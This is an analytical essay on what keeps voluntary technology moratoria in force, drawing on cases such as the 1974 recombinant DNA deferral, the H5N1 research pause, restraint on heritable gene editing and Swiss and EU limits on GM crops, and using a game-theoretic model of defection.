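# What keeps voluntary technology moratoria going: recombinant DNA, gain-of-function research, heritable gene editing and GM crops

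## What a voluntary moratorium is and how to tell whether it lasts

A moratorium is a suspension of an activity, meant to be temporary or at least open to review. The term is used for pauses in whaling, nuclear testing, mining and scientific research. A moratorium is voluntary when the people who could carry out the activity hold back from it themselves, and no law punishes them for breaking the moratorium. The best-known example dates from 1974, when biologists put off certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. Since then, scientists, research funders and governments have also held back work on dangerous viruses, the editing of human embryos and the planting of genetically modified (GM) crops. Some of these restraints ended in about a year, while Switzerland's moratorium on GM crops has lasted two decades.

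Little has been written about why some moratoria last and others do not. Herzog and Parson (2016), in *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, compared twelve moratoria to judge whether one would suit climate engineering, and found that no earlier study had drawn on more than two. In their account, anyone who declares a moratorium has to decide which activities it covers, who adopts it, whom it binds and how it ends. A moratorium's exit condition is the date, finding or decision meant to end it. The choice of exit condition matters because people can argue for years over whether they understand a risk well enough, while everyone can tell when a set date has arrived.

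### The four technologies

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining genetic material from different sources. For example, a biologist can put the rat gene for insulin into a bacterium, which then copies the gene as it divides. When researchers learned to make recombinant DNA in the early 1970s, they expected great gains for science and medicine, but some worried that an altered microbe might escape the laboratory and spread disease.

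Gain-of-function research gives a microbe new or stronger properties so researchers can learn which genetic changes produce them. The U.S. Government (2014) gave the example of altering flu viruses so that they spread more easily or cause worse disease. The experiments that started the public controversy produced H5N1 bird flu viruses that could pass between ferrets. Supporters expect the research to help with surveillance and vaccines, while critics fear that an accident or deliberate misuse could start a pandemic.

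Heritable gene editing means changing the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos to create a child who can pass the change on. The usual tool, CRISPR-Cas9, pairs a cutting protein with a strand of RNA that guides the protein to a matching stretch of DNA (Guttinger 2017, *Trust in Science*). The cell repairs the cut, and the researcher uses the repair to alter the sequence. The guide sometimes binds to a stretch that matches only roughly, and even an accurate cut can have unpredicted effects. Somatic gene editing applies the same tool to a patient's non-reproductive cells, so the patient's children do not inherit the change.

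GM crops are plants whose DNA scientists have altered to resist pests, improve nutrition or slow spoilage. They became widely available in the late 1990s and, according to Herzog and Parson, make up most US plantings of several major crops. Scientific reviews have repeatedly found their health and environmental risks similar to those of conventional crops. Opponents also object to the power of large seed companies and distrust regulators, and a safety review does not address those concerns.

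### Bans, funding pauses, slow approvals and norms

SRM360's *SRM bans and moratoria*, a guide to the governance of solar geoengineering, defines a ban as permanent and a moratorium as lasting until certain conditions are met. In practice, a moratorium can become a ban without anyone deciding that it should. The law and policy site Just Security gives the example of commercial whaling, which governments paused in 1982 until they had assessed whale stocks, and which is now under a de facto ban. In other cases, a ban was the aim from the start. In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper written in 1997 for the US National Bioethics Advisory Commission, Cook-Deegan called this "a ban I don't want to call a ban".

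A funding pause is a funder's refusal to pay for an activity that others can still legally do. Cook-Deegan's main example is research on human embryos and fetuses, which the US government did not fund for most of the period from 1974 to 1997. Congress knew that private clinics would continue the work, and they did, without federal oversight.

Officials can also stop an activity by approving nothing. In 1999 twelve EU member states, enough to block any approval, announced that they would suspend new authorisations of GM crops until the EU had stricter rules. The first approval under the new rules came in 2004. The EU maintains that it never had a moratorium, only a "normal process of assessment". Herzog and Parson count this denial among the reasons the delay did so little to settle the argument about risk, since it meant that nobody used the suspension to answer the open questions.

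A professional norm is looser still. It is a shared view among scientists that responsible colleagues do not do a certain thing. In 2015 a group of biologists and others wrote that they would "strongly discourage" clinical attempts to edit the human germline, the cells that carry DNA to the next generation. Guttinger treats their call as a partial and temporary ban, but it set no date and in its first form was closer to a norm. In 2019, after a scientist in China announced the birth of gene-edited twins, a second group explicitly called for a moratorium and, as MIT Technology Review reported, suggested that five years "might be appropriate".

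### How voluntary the restraints were

The 1974 deferral comes closest to a purely voluntary moratorium. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences asked scientists throughout the world to join its members in putting off two types of recombinant DNA experiment, and its only means of enforcement was the opinion of colleagues.

The flu researchers' pause of January 2012 looks much the same on paper. Thirty-nine of them signed a letter promising to stop for 60 days. But CIDRAP News, in *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012), also reported that the US agencies that conduct or fund such research would abide by the pause, and one of those agencies had sponsored both of the disputed studies. Ron Fouchier, the lead signer, acknowledged that the organisers were worried about a government move to stop the work. No law bound them, then, but they were hardly choosing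 between pausing and carrying on undisturbed. (Herzog and Parson see a similar wish to forestall outside rules in 1974, mixed with real caution.)

In October 2014 the U.S. Government (2014) went further and stopped new funding for gain-of-function research on influenza and on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS, two severe respiratory diseases. This funding stop was not voluntary, but the same announcement also encouraged researchers with existing grants or private money to join "a voluntary pause".

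Switzerland's moratorium is law, so it binds farmers and seed companies whether or not they agree with it. According to *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*, a page from the Swiss federal biosafety committee (SECB), voters approved the moratorium in 2005, and nobody may grow GM plants commercially until it expires. For all four technologies, insiders are people who could carry out the suspended activity, and outsiders are people who have a stake in it but could not. In the Swiss case, farmers and seed companies are insiders, and most of the voters were outsiders.

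Whether a moratorium on heritable gene editing is voluntary depends on the country. Germany and Denmark had made such editing a crime by 1997, as Cook-Deegan noted, so a German biologist who heeded the 2015 call gave up nothing that the law had allowed. Under the 2019 proposal, as summarized in Progress Educational Trust's *Call for temporary ban on heritable genome editing in humans*, nations would "voluntarily commit" to approving clinical use only on certain conditions. This moved the choice to governments, and a moratorium that is voluntary for a state may be compulsory for everyone in it. Arms-control specialists also apply the term to states, and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP, 2024) defines a moratorium as a state's voluntary suspension of specific military activities.

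The table runs from the most voluntary restraint to the most binding.

| Restraint | Who had to hold back | What a breach would cost them | Exit condition at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Scientists worldwide | Colleagues' disapproval | Better knowledge of the hazards, or adequate ways to contain them |
| Bird flu transmission research, 2012 | The 39 signers and US-funded laboratories | Disapproval, perhaps US funding | 60 days |
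| Heritable gene editing, 2015 | Scientists and clinicians | Disapproval; prosecution in some countries | Better knowledge of safety and efficacy |
| Gain-of-function research, 2014 | Applicants for new US grants | The grant | A new federal policy |
| GM crops in the EU, 1999 | Companies seeking approval | No lawful sale without approval | Stricter EU rules |
| GM crops in Switzerland, 2005 | Farmers and seed companies | A breach of the law | The end of 2010 |

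### Four things that "lasting" can mean

A moratorium's durability is how long people observe and renew it. The number of months is a poor measure on its own. The flu research pause was meant to last 60 days and lasted about a year, but critics still thought it ended too soon. It is better to assess compliance, public support, political renewal and success separately, because a moratorium can do well on one and badly on another.

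Compliance depends on insiders. Cook-Deegan knew of no violation of the 1974 deferral while it was voluntary, although some researchers thought the hazards too slight to justify it. A defection is a case of someone doing the suspended activity while the restraint is in force. The restraint on heritable editing has had at least one known defection, the work behind the twins announced in 2018.

Public support means outsiders' support for the moratorium, which can differ from their view of the technology. A survey at the time of the Swiss parliament's second most recent extension of its moratorium found 79 percent in favour of the extension and 73 percent opposed to GM crops, according to VLOG's *Switzerland extends moratorium also for new genetic engineering*. At least six percent of respondents therefore backed the moratorium without opposing the crops.

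Those with the authority to extend a moratorium may renew it without being enthusiastic about it. In 2025 the lower house of the Swiss parliament voted 153 to 42 to extend the country's genetic engineering moratorium by another five years to gain time, according to bluewin's *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years*. The government had also wanted more time in 2009, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *GMO-free agriculture*. Members of the World Trade Organization have repeatedly extended a moratorium on one kind of intellectual-property complaint because they agree on nothing else, and Herzog and Parson point out that they have done so without substantive discussion.

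A moratorium succeeds if it does what the people who declared it said it was for. The flu researchers wanted time to explain the benefits of their work and to show that it was safe. They kept their promise to stop, but Herzog and Parson judge that the pause failed in its aim, because outsiders felt that nobody had consulted them and public concern grew.

The end of a moratorium is not always a failure. The recombinant DNA deferral ended for most experiments at the conference that the scientists who proposed it had called for, and safety rules graded by risk took its place. A moratorium can also fail without anyone lifting it. Herzog and Parson warn, in discussing human cloning, that a narrowly drafted restraint may erode into "a symbolic commitment" as scientists develop techniques that its wording does not cover.

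### Visible alternative benefits

People may find it easier to go without a technology if they get something else instead. Visible alternative benefits are gains people can see from work the moratorium permits, or from substitutes for what it suspends. They come in three kinds, which may affect support differently.

Some moratoria permit other uses of the same technology. The Hastings Center's *Moratorium on Human Genome Editing* describes the 2019 proposal on heritable editing as leaving laboratory research and somatic editing alone, so doctors could go on developing treatments for living patients. The Swiss moratorium on GM crops allows field trials and the sale of GM food and feed.

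Others come from substitutes that meet the same need. The clearest example is nuclear testing. Nuclear states can now check their warheads without exploding them, and Herzog and Parson suggest that this may have reduced their interest in testing. In 2014, the US government wrote that the merits of gain-of-function experiments must be compared with those of "potentially safer approaches".

The third kind is a promise about what will follow the pause. Guttinger describes the 2015 call on germline editing as such a promise: scientists would hold back for now, and the public would later get a technology that was powerful and safe. Nobody can see that benefit yet, and its effect on support depends on whether people believe the promise.

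Forgone benefits, the gains people believe they are losing because of a moratorium, create pressure to end it. Insiders are usually the first to list them. In October 2012 Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka argued in *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended* that further experiments would show which mutations to watch for in wild viruses and help to identify vaccine candidates. They conceded that the work "may or may not result in immediate applications". To limit such losses, the 2014 funding pause let the head of a funding agency exempt research that was urgently necessary for public health or national security.

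The more persuasively scientists describe a technology's future benefits, the more reason they give people to resent waiting for them during a pause. A substitute carries less of this risk because it meets part of the need now. If a permitted use succeeds, such as a somatic treatment, it might satisfy people, or it might persuade them that the technology is ready for embryos.

### What the evidence can and cannot show

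Founding letters and official texts record what a moratorium covered and when it was due to end, but their authors were also writing for effect, as the EU's denial shows. Participants know more but also have more at stake. The three flu scientists who declared in 2012 that some countries had met the conditions for resuming led the research that was on hold. The loose wording of the exit condition also left them room for interpretation. The World Health Organization's consultation had recommended waiting until "the relevant authorities" clarified the safety conditions, and the three argued that this could not mean the authorities of every country.

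Press reports appear quickly but are often imprecise about a moratorium's scope. MIT Technology Review described the 2019 proposal as a call for "a total ban on human germline editing", although the proposal exempted laboratory research.

Compliance is the hardest thing to establish because a breach becomes known only if someone reveals it. In early 1977, researchers in San Francisco broke the federal rules that had replaced the recombinant DNA deferral, at first by mistake. They learned of the error by March, but the public didn't learn of it until a reporter revealed it at the end of September. A lack of known violations is therefore good evidence that open defiance was rare but weaker evidence that nobody cheated.

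Surveys include the outsiders whom the documents leave out, but each measures opinion at one moment, and it matters who paid for it. The Swiss poll came from a platform financed by Syngenta and Bayer, which sell seeds. VLOG, a German association for GM-free food, passed it on. The result is easier to believe than most because it ran against the sponsors' commercial interest. Experiments in which researchers vary what they tell people about a technology's benefits can show whether that information changes opinion. But they measure what people say soon after reading a text, and a moratorium has to keep its support for years.

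Comparisons between moratoria are limited by the small number of cases and by how scholars choose them. In 2016, Herzog and Parson included only moratoria that had taken effect and that other scholars had already written about. They left out heritable gene editing because they saw only proposals for a moratorium. Such a sample omits calls for a moratorium that scientists ignored, so it probably makes restraint look easier to start than it is.

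## Theories of why a moratorium holds or breaks

Herzog and Parson based their theory on a comparison of twelve moratoria, seven in international diplomacy and five in the life sciences. Moratoria on similar subjects turned out quite differently, so they sorted the cases by purpose. A risk-management moratorium gives people time to assess and control a danger. A principled-conflict moratorium is a partial victory for people who think the activity is wrong in itself. A bargaining moratorium stops rivals from taking steps that could wreck a negotiation. Seven of the cases fit one type, and five combine two.

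| Type | Cases wholly of this type | Cases partly of this type |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-management | Recombinant DNA; gain-of-function research | Dumping radioactive waste at sea; whaling; human cloning; GM crops in the EU |
| Principled-conflict | US funding of embryo and fetal research | Dumping radioactive waste at sea; whaling; human cloning; Antarctic mining |
| Bargaining | Antarctic territorial claims; oil drilling on the US–Mexican sea boundary; WTO complaints over intellectual property; nuclear testing | Antarctic mining; GM crops in the EU |

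### Who supports each type, and how each fails

Insiders can support a risk-management moratorium, and they started it in both of the clear cases. Some share the public's worry, while others think the danger is slight but expect outsiders to impose more burdensome restrictions if scientists do nothing. The moratorium has to cover the dangerous work without blocking the research needed to judge the danger. This was easy for recombinant DNA and flu research because the main fear was a laboratory leak, and specialists could study containment without repeating the suspended experiments.

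The condition for ending a voluntary moratorium has to be strict enough to convince outsiders that the assessment was done properly. Herzog and Parson contrast the 1974 deferral of recombinant DNA experiments, which led to cautious rules that officials could later relax, with the flu researchers' pause, whose assessment and controls struck outsiders as too permissive.

People who think an activity is wrong in itself would rather have a ban. They settle for a moratorium when they lack the votes for one, because the promise of a review attracts allies who worry only about risk. Herzog and Parson expect insiders never to support a principled-conflict moratorium, so a government or another outside authority has to impose it. Opponents of the activity want a broad scope and an exit condition that is hard to meet, and its supporters want the reverse. Neither side has much reason to defer to an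 expert assessment.

US funding of research on human embryos and fetuses is the one pure case of a moratorium that lasted because nobody was left to grant approval. Federal rules from 1975 allowed the more contentious projects only after review by an ethics board. The board's charter and funding ran out in 1980 and nobody renewed them, but the rules still required its review. Cook-Deegan traces the loss to a decision to spend the board's budget on a new bioethics commission.

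A moral dispute can end with one side winning. In 1983 the parties to a treaty on marine pollution suspended the dumping of radioactive waste at sea until experts had assessed the risk. The experts never found evidence of significant harm, but by 1993 public pressure had turned most governments against dumping, and they banned it. A dispute can also become less important. Herzog and Parson give the example of embryo research, where scientists developed sources of stem cells that did not require embryos.

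Only insiders take part in a bargaining moratorium, and in all the cases that Herzog and Parson studied the insiders were states. They know roughly what they want, and they suspend acts that each finds tempting and the others would find provocative. In the 1990s, for example, Mexico feared that American companies would drain oil reservoirs that straddled the two countries' boundary in the Gulf of Mexico. A treaty adopted in 2000 therefore barred drilling within 1.4 nautical miles of the boundary for ten years. The two governments extended the moratorium until they had a detailed agreement on shared reservoirs, and then ended it.

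The terms of a bargaining moratorium must be fair enough for every party to comply, and they must last until the parties agree. Such a moratorium can break if talks stall. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958 and resumed in 1961, after negotiations had faltered and France had tested its first bomb. But stalled talks can also prolong a moratorium. The WTO's moratorium on intellectual-property complaints began in the mid-1990s and was meant to last five years, but it was extended many times.

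The typology explains why scientists welcome some moratoria and resent others. It is less useful for predicting what will happen, partly because, as Herzog and Parson acknowledge, participants can have different purposes and change them. Only two cases fit the risk-management type cleanly. One succeeded and the other failed, but two cases are too few to show which of their many differences mattered.

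### Human cloning and commercial whaling

In the human cloning case, insiders gave up one use of a technique to protect its other uses. In 1997 a Scottish team announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. The team had moved the nucleus of a body cell into an egg whose own nucleus had been removed, a method that might one day work in humans. Ten days later President Clinton barred federal funding for cloning human beings and asked privately funded researchers to hold off while a bioethics commission studied the question. The Biotechnology Industry Organization, a trade association, quickly agreed and urged Clinton to oppose hasty laws that might stop researchers from copying cells for medical purposes.

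Several scientific societies then adopted five-year moratoria on cloning a child. In 1998 a scientist announced that he intended to clone humans before Congress could prohibit it. Senators introduced a bill that would have made it a crime to create human embryos by the Dolly method for any purpose. Drug companies, medical organisations and research groups campaigned against the bill, arguing that the voluntary moratoria and the Food and Drug Administration's existing powers gave enough protection. A filibuster stopped the bill.

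Insiders gave up little under the moratorium. In 1997 Cook-Deegan found it hard to imagine an urgent clinical reason to clone a person. Herzog and Parson nonetheless suspected that the moratorium was unstable. The commission had called the cloning of a child morally unacceptable, but its members struggled to agree on the ethics, so they based their case mainly on health risks to the child. If researchers made cloning safer, the moratorium would lose its stated reason, even though the moral objection remained.

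With whaling, outsiders imposed a moratorium on insiders who never accepted it. Fifteen whaling nations set up the International Whaling Commission in 1946 to manage their industry. States opposed to whaling later joined, and in 1982 the commission voted by 25 to 7 to set all commercial catch limits at zero from 1986. It was to reconsider the limits after its scientists reported in 1990. The scientists found that whalers could safely hunt some stocks under quotas, but the majority refused to lift the moratorium until the commission had procedures for enforcing them. The chairman of the scientific committee then resigned, and talks on the procedures stalled.

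Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993, which the commission's rules allowed because Norway had objected to the moratorium at the start. Japan continued to kill whales under an exception for research. When Herzog and Parson wrote in 2016, the moratorium was still formally in force and catches were far lower than before it. The moratorium had done very well by the measure of political renewal, but the most determined whaling states had found ways around it.

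Lieberman, Gray and Groom (2011), in *Moratoria in international politics*, compared the whaling moratorium with the EU's suspension of GM approvals. Both formally postponed a decision until scientists knew more. Lieberman and colleagues concluded that in practice the whaling moratorium was a moral condemnation of killing whales, while the GM suspension calmed a political dispute when the EU was under pressure from its member states over the environment and from the United States over trade. Herzog and Parson similarly note that violence by opponents of GM crops declined after the suspension, whereas activists and whalers kept clashing at sea.

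The stated condition for ending a moratorium can be misleading if taken literally. A scientific review, for example, can end a moratorium only if the result would change the minds of the people keeping it in force.

### A simple model of defection

Insiders may all prefer that everyone hold back and still fail to do so, because each would gain most by carrying on while the others wait, and nobody wants to be the only one who waits. Social scientists call this a collective-action problem. According to Herzog and Parson, a voluntary moratorium can overcome it by coordinating people's choices and putting pressure on the reluctant. Funders and regulators can add incentives or penalties.

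The prisoner's dilemma, a standard model in game theory, illustrates these incentives, here with invented numbers. Two laboratories decide each year whether to hold back or defect. Each receives R if both hold back and P if both defect. If only one defects, it receives T, which includes the credit for being first, and the other receives the least. T is larger than R, which is larger than P.

In any single year, defecting pays more whatever the other laboratory does. But the two laboratories will meet again, and each can resolve to hold back until the other defects and then to defect every year afterwards. Let d be the weight, between 0 and 1, that a laboratory gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. It is low if the laboratory is impatient or doubts that the moratorium will survive another year. Holding back indefinitely is worth

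R + dR + d²R + … = R/(1 − d).

Defecting brings T once and P in every later year, which is worth

T + dP/(1 − d).

Holding back is at least as good if the first amount is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − d) gives R ≥ T − d(T − P), and therefore

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The numerator is the immediate gain from defecting, and the denominator is that gain plus R − P, the amount the defector loses in each later year.

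| Situation | T | R | P | Lowest d at which restraint holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0.50 |
| The prize for defecting grows | 18 | 6 | 2 | 0.75 |
| An alternative adds 2 to every payoff | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0.50 |
| A substitute makes the prize smaller | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0.33 |
| A benefit is available only while restraint holds | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0.25 |

In the baseline case, restraint holds only if a laboratory values next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's. A larger prize makes restraint harder to sustain. For example, governments agreed in 1991 to suspend mining in Antarctica for fifty years, with a clause that could let a state withdraw after that. Herzog and Parson doubt that even a stricter moratorium would survive the discovery of a very valuable deposit.

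The third row of the table is the most relevant to alternative benefits. Suppose a funder gives both laboratories generous grants for safer work, whether or not they defect. Both are better off, but a defector still gains 4 this year and loses 4 in each later year, so the threshold stays at 0.5.

A laboratory gains less by breaking a moratorium if a safer substitute yields much of the same knowledge. Russia, which had rejected the moratorium on dumping radioactive waste at sea, gave up its plans to continue dumping after Japan promised aid for a processing plant on land. The terms of a moratorium can also reduce what a state stands to gain. Under the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, nothing a state does while the treaty is in force can strengthen its territorial claim, so there is little point in building a base for that purpose.

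Researchers have a reason to keep a moratorium if breaking it would lose them another benefit. The cloning researchers had such a reason, because Congress could have outlawed their permitted work if somebody had cloned a child. Cook-Deegan describes a similar motive among scientists working under the recombinant DNA rules, who understood that a breach could threaten the whole field. For insiders, then, an alternative helps only if it replaces the prize or if a breach would put it at risk, as with the cloning researchers' permitted work.

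Meeting the threshold makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. Two laboratories that expect each other to defect will do so even if both are patient. The model also applies only if both prefer joint restraint to joint defection. A researcher who thinks the danger is imaginary would prefer that everyone resume work, and will hold back only under pressure from colleagues or outsiders.

Most moratoria have many participants. If one laboratory in fifty defects, the other forty-nine would mainly hurt themselves by abandoning the moratorium, so they do better to punish the defector. Martin Cline, a haematologist in Los Angeles, broke US rules in 1980 by trying gene therapy on two patients abroad, and lost his department chairmanship and several grants. Cook-Deegan concludes from this and other cases that research moratoria generally work but that isolated individuals may violate them.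 For some technologies, a single violation is enough to cause the harm the moratorium was meant to prevent.

Punishment also depends on somebody noticing the breach. Simon Cleobury, an arms-control specialist, points out in RSIS's *Can Moratoria Break the Current Arms Control and Disarmament Deadlock?* (2024) that a nuclear test would be obvious, but a state could secretly prepare for one or go on producing material for bombs. The moratorium on dumping radioactive waste had the same weakness. Russia denied having dumped any until a 1993 report disclosed that the Soviet Union had done so routinely.

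Cleobury also argues that a moratorium can become stronger with age. As states come to regard the restraint as normal, a breach does them more political damage. The model cannot capture this effect because its payoffs never change.

Finally, the model leaves out voters. They cannot defect, and their support for a moratorium depends on whether they think it protects them and what they think they give up for it. A new treatment from permitted research might make them more willing to wait, even if it does not reduce an insider's temptation to defect. The model therefore cannot predict how visible benefits affect public opinion.

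### Can research bring a moratorium to an end?

A risk-management moratorium is meant to end when people know enough about the danger, but it may prevent them from finding out. Guttinger argues that scientists solved this problem for recombinant DNA through containment, but that containment cannot work for human gene editing.

1. A precautionary restriction applies before anyone has proved that an activity is harmful. To lift it, researchers need evidence about the risk, and they have to gather that evidence without causing the harm. For example, airlines once made passengers switch off electronic devices during take-off and landing, and manufacturers could test the danger in empty aircraft on the ground.
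2. The scientists who met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 to decide the future of the recombinant DNA deferral used a two-step strategy. Researchers would first confine altered microbes to secure laboratories and then study them there. The strategy succeeds if the containment works and if the experiments that are possible inside it can answer the question about risk.
3. The 2015 call for restraint on gene editing has the same structure. An embryo cannot survive outside the laboratory, so a rule against implanting edited embryos contains the edits completely. The embryos are confined to an early stage of development, much as the microbes were confined to a building.
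4. Within that limit, researchers can learn whether the editing tool changes the right stretch of DNA, because any error occurs soon after they inject it. The widely used 14-day rule permits destructive research on embryos up to that age.
5. They cannot learn everything that an accurate edit will do to a person. Its effects could appear at any stage of life, so a complete test would require edited embryos to grow into adults.
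6. Researchers could sacrifice as many microbes as they liked, since microbes have no special moral status. People do, and here the subject of the experiment is the very person whom the restraint should protect.

Guttinger concludes that researchers cannot both keep the containment and run the decisive experiment, so the "prudent" path that scientists promised in 2015 is riskier than it sounds. He considers whether researchers could study animals instead, or governments could extend the 14-day limit. Animal studies would not be enough, because regulators still require human trials for medicines and a GM plant still needs a field test. A longer limit would not show the effects of an edit in childhood or later.

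A more serious objection is that the argument would count against the first human trial of almost any medicine. Nobody knows the lifelong effects of a new drug before the first patient takes it. Regulators allow a trial when the earlier evidence is good enough and the likely benefit justifies the remaining risk. Trials usually begin with a few people. Heritable editing might begin the same way, with a narrow change to prevent a grave disease.

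Cook-Deegan discussed a comparable case in 1997. Mitochondria, small structures inside cells, have a few genes of their own, which a child inherits only from its mother. Researchers had proposed to prevent mitochondrial disease by moving the nucleus of the mother's egg into a donor's egg. He argued that if animal experiments showed the method to be safe, a ban would clearly restrict a couple's freedom to have a healthy child, and it was hard to say what harm the ban would prevent.

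Guttinger could answer that an adult can consent to a drug trial, while a child born from an edited embryo cannot, and may pass an editing error on to their own children. That makes the first use harder to justify, but not impossible. The objection therefore refutes the idea that the restraint could never justifiably end. It does not refute his point that laboratory evidence alone cannot end it, because somebody also has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

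Guttinger's explanation of the earlier success is less secure. He says "we don't know (yet)" whether contained experiments had settled the risks of altered organisms, because some scientists still dispute the studies. For the sake of the comparison, he assumes that the strategy worked. Flu researchers could also rely on laboratory containment, but their pause still failed to reassure its critics, so containment cannot have been sufficient in the 1970s, though it may have been necessary.

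### Five predictions

These theories suggest five conditions that should make a moratorium more durable. The histories, surveys and experiments can test them.

1. **Clear exit conditions.** Insiders should comply more reliably when they can tell what will end the moratorium. The repeated game gives a reason for doubt. If both laboratories know which year is the last, neither has anything to lose by defecting in that year, so neither has a reason to hold back in the year before, and so on back to the start. In practice scientists still need their colleagues' good opinion after a moratorium ends, and those who can see the end know that they are losing only time. The prediction fails if insiders abandon moratoria with clear exit conditions as readily as vague ones.

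2. **Few insiders.** Restraint should last longer when few people can do the work and they know one another. Herzog and Parson doubt that shared norms would be enough for climate engineering, because its researchers may be more numerous and less closely connected than those in the earlier cases. CRISPR should have made restraint harder for the same reason. As Guttinger explains, older editing tools needed a specially designed protein for each target, while CRISPR needs only a new guide RNA, which is cheaper and easier to make.

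3. **Trusted assessors.** Outsiders should be readier to accept the end of a moratorium if they trust the people who judged the risk. This should matter most when the dispute is really about risk. The whaling commission's scientists could not satisfy governments that objected to whaling itself, and more scientific authority would probably not have helped.

4. **Low forgone benefits.** A moratorium should lose support as people come to believe that it is costing them more. The United States had stopped dumping radioactive waste at sea in 1970 because it was not the cheapest method, and it observed the 1983 moratorium. Britain and the Soviet Union still used the method and carried on. Cook-Deegan likewise thought that scientists' respect for a restriction has limits when they believe strongly in the knowledge they could gain.

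5. **Substitutes.** Insiders should hold back longer if they can meet the same need in another way, or if defecting would cost them a benefit they already have. Other gains from permitted work should make little difference to insiders, although they may affect voters. Evidence that insiders hold back longer merely because they have other profitable work, which they would keep after a breach, would count against the model.

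## The recombinant DNA moratorium, 1974 to 1976, and the rules that replaced it

The 1974 moratorium grew out of an earlier pause in one laboratory. In 1971 Paul Berg's group at Stanford University was studying SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours in animals. Janet Mertz, a graduate student, planned to copy the virus's genes in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. She described the plan on a summer course, and Robert Pollack, who taught the course, feared that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer genes among people. He telephoned Berg and urged him to stop. Berg was annoyed and thought the danger slight, but after consulting colleagues he put the experiment on hold.

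*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) recounts how the pause kept Berg's group from achieving a scientific first. In 1972 Mertz and a colleague found a much easier way to join pieces of DNA. She used it to attach SV40 to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that a bacterium copies along with its own. When someone asked at a meeting that August whether she had put the result into bacteria, she answered that she had destroyed it. Stanley Cohen, also at Stanford, and Herbert Boyer, at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), had no tumour virus to worry about. In 1973 they used the same method to join two plasmids, which bacteria then copied. John Morrow, another of Berg's students, later worked with Cohen and Boyer to copy frog genes in bacteria, and Berg learned of it only afterwards.

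Boyer announced the plasmid result in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a private meeting of about 140 molecular biologists. The participants voted overwhelmingly to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and by a smaller majority to publish their letter. It appeared in *Science* in September, signed by the meeting's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll. The Academy asked Berg to lead a committee. By then, according to Time's *Doomsday*, scientists were requesting plasmids for the same kind of tumour virus experiment Berg had given up. "I was really shocked," he recalled. His own restraint had not stopped others, and in April 1974 the committee decided to appeal to the whole field.

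### What scientists agreed to put off

The appeal appeared in *Science* on 26 July 1974 as Berg, Baltimore and colleagues' *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), usually known as the Berg letter. Its eleven signers included Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure. They asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment:

1. Making new plasmids that could give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to produce toxins, that those bacteria did not already have. This type also covered new combinations of resistance to medically useful antibiotics, unless plasmids with the same combination already existed in nature.
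2. Joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids, or to other DNA that can copy itself inside a cell.

The letter allowed all other experiments to continue, including the copying of animal genes in bacteria, which Morrow had just shown to be possible. It said only that the animal-gene experiments "should not be undertaken lightly", because animal DNA contains sequences in common with some tumour viruses. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a study for an institute concerned with AI risk, notes that the committee kept its list short partly so that other scientists would accept it.

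The letter set a loose condition for ending the moratorium. Scientists were to wait until somebody had tried to evaluate the hazards and there was "some resolution of the outstanding questions". But the letter also called for an international meeting early the following year, which gave everyone an approximate date.

About 140 scientists came to the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. The meeting ended at noon on 27 February, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) by Donald Fredrickson, who for most of the controversy directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of the research. By then the moratorium had lasted seven months and a day, counted from the letter's publication.

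The participants agreed that most work should resume, with containment matched to the estimated risk. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues' conference report, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), described two kinds of barrier. Physical containment ranged from lab coats and a ban on eating at the bench to airlocks and compulsory showers. Biological containment meant using bacteria and plasmids that could not survive outside the laboratory. The report also listed experiments that nobody should do yet.

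| Experiment | July 1974 to February 1975 | After Asilomar |
|---|---|---|
| Giving bacteria new antibiotic resistance | Deferred | For human pathogens, allowed in moderate- or high-risk laboratories |
| Copying toxin genes | Deferred if the bacteria lacked them | Deferred |
| Joining animal virus DNA to plasmids | Deferred | Allowed in moderate-risk laboratories, usually with weakened bacteria |
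| Copying random pieces of mammal or bird DNA in bacteria | Allowed, with a call for care | Allowed only in moderate-risk laboratories with weakened bacteria |
| Copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes | Not listed separately | Deferred |
| Growing more than 10 litres of a culture that can make harmful products | Not listed | Deferred |

For some researchers, the end of the moratorium therefore brought tighter limits. Before Asilomar, they could copy random pieces of mammal DNA in ordinary laboratory bacteria if they thought it wise. Afterwards, they needed weakened strains, which other scientists were still developing. Watson later remembered a delay of "a couple of" years. The formal moratorium lasted seven months, but many researchers waited longer to do the experiments they wanted.

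An NIH advisory committee met the day after the conference and adopted interim rules. The full guidelines, issued on 23 June 1976, set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three levels of biological containment. At the middle biological level, no more than about one bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory. For most American researchers, the restraint had become a condition of funding, because anyone who took NIH money had to comply.

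### Did everyone observe it?

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* states that the moratorium "was universally observed". Grace reaches the same conclusion, and according to her notes the phrase comes from an article that Berg wrote with Singer in 1995 and another that he wrote in 2004. Berg was well placed to hear of a breach, but he was also defending his own initiative. Cook-Deegan separately stated that he knew of no violation, which gives the claim some support.

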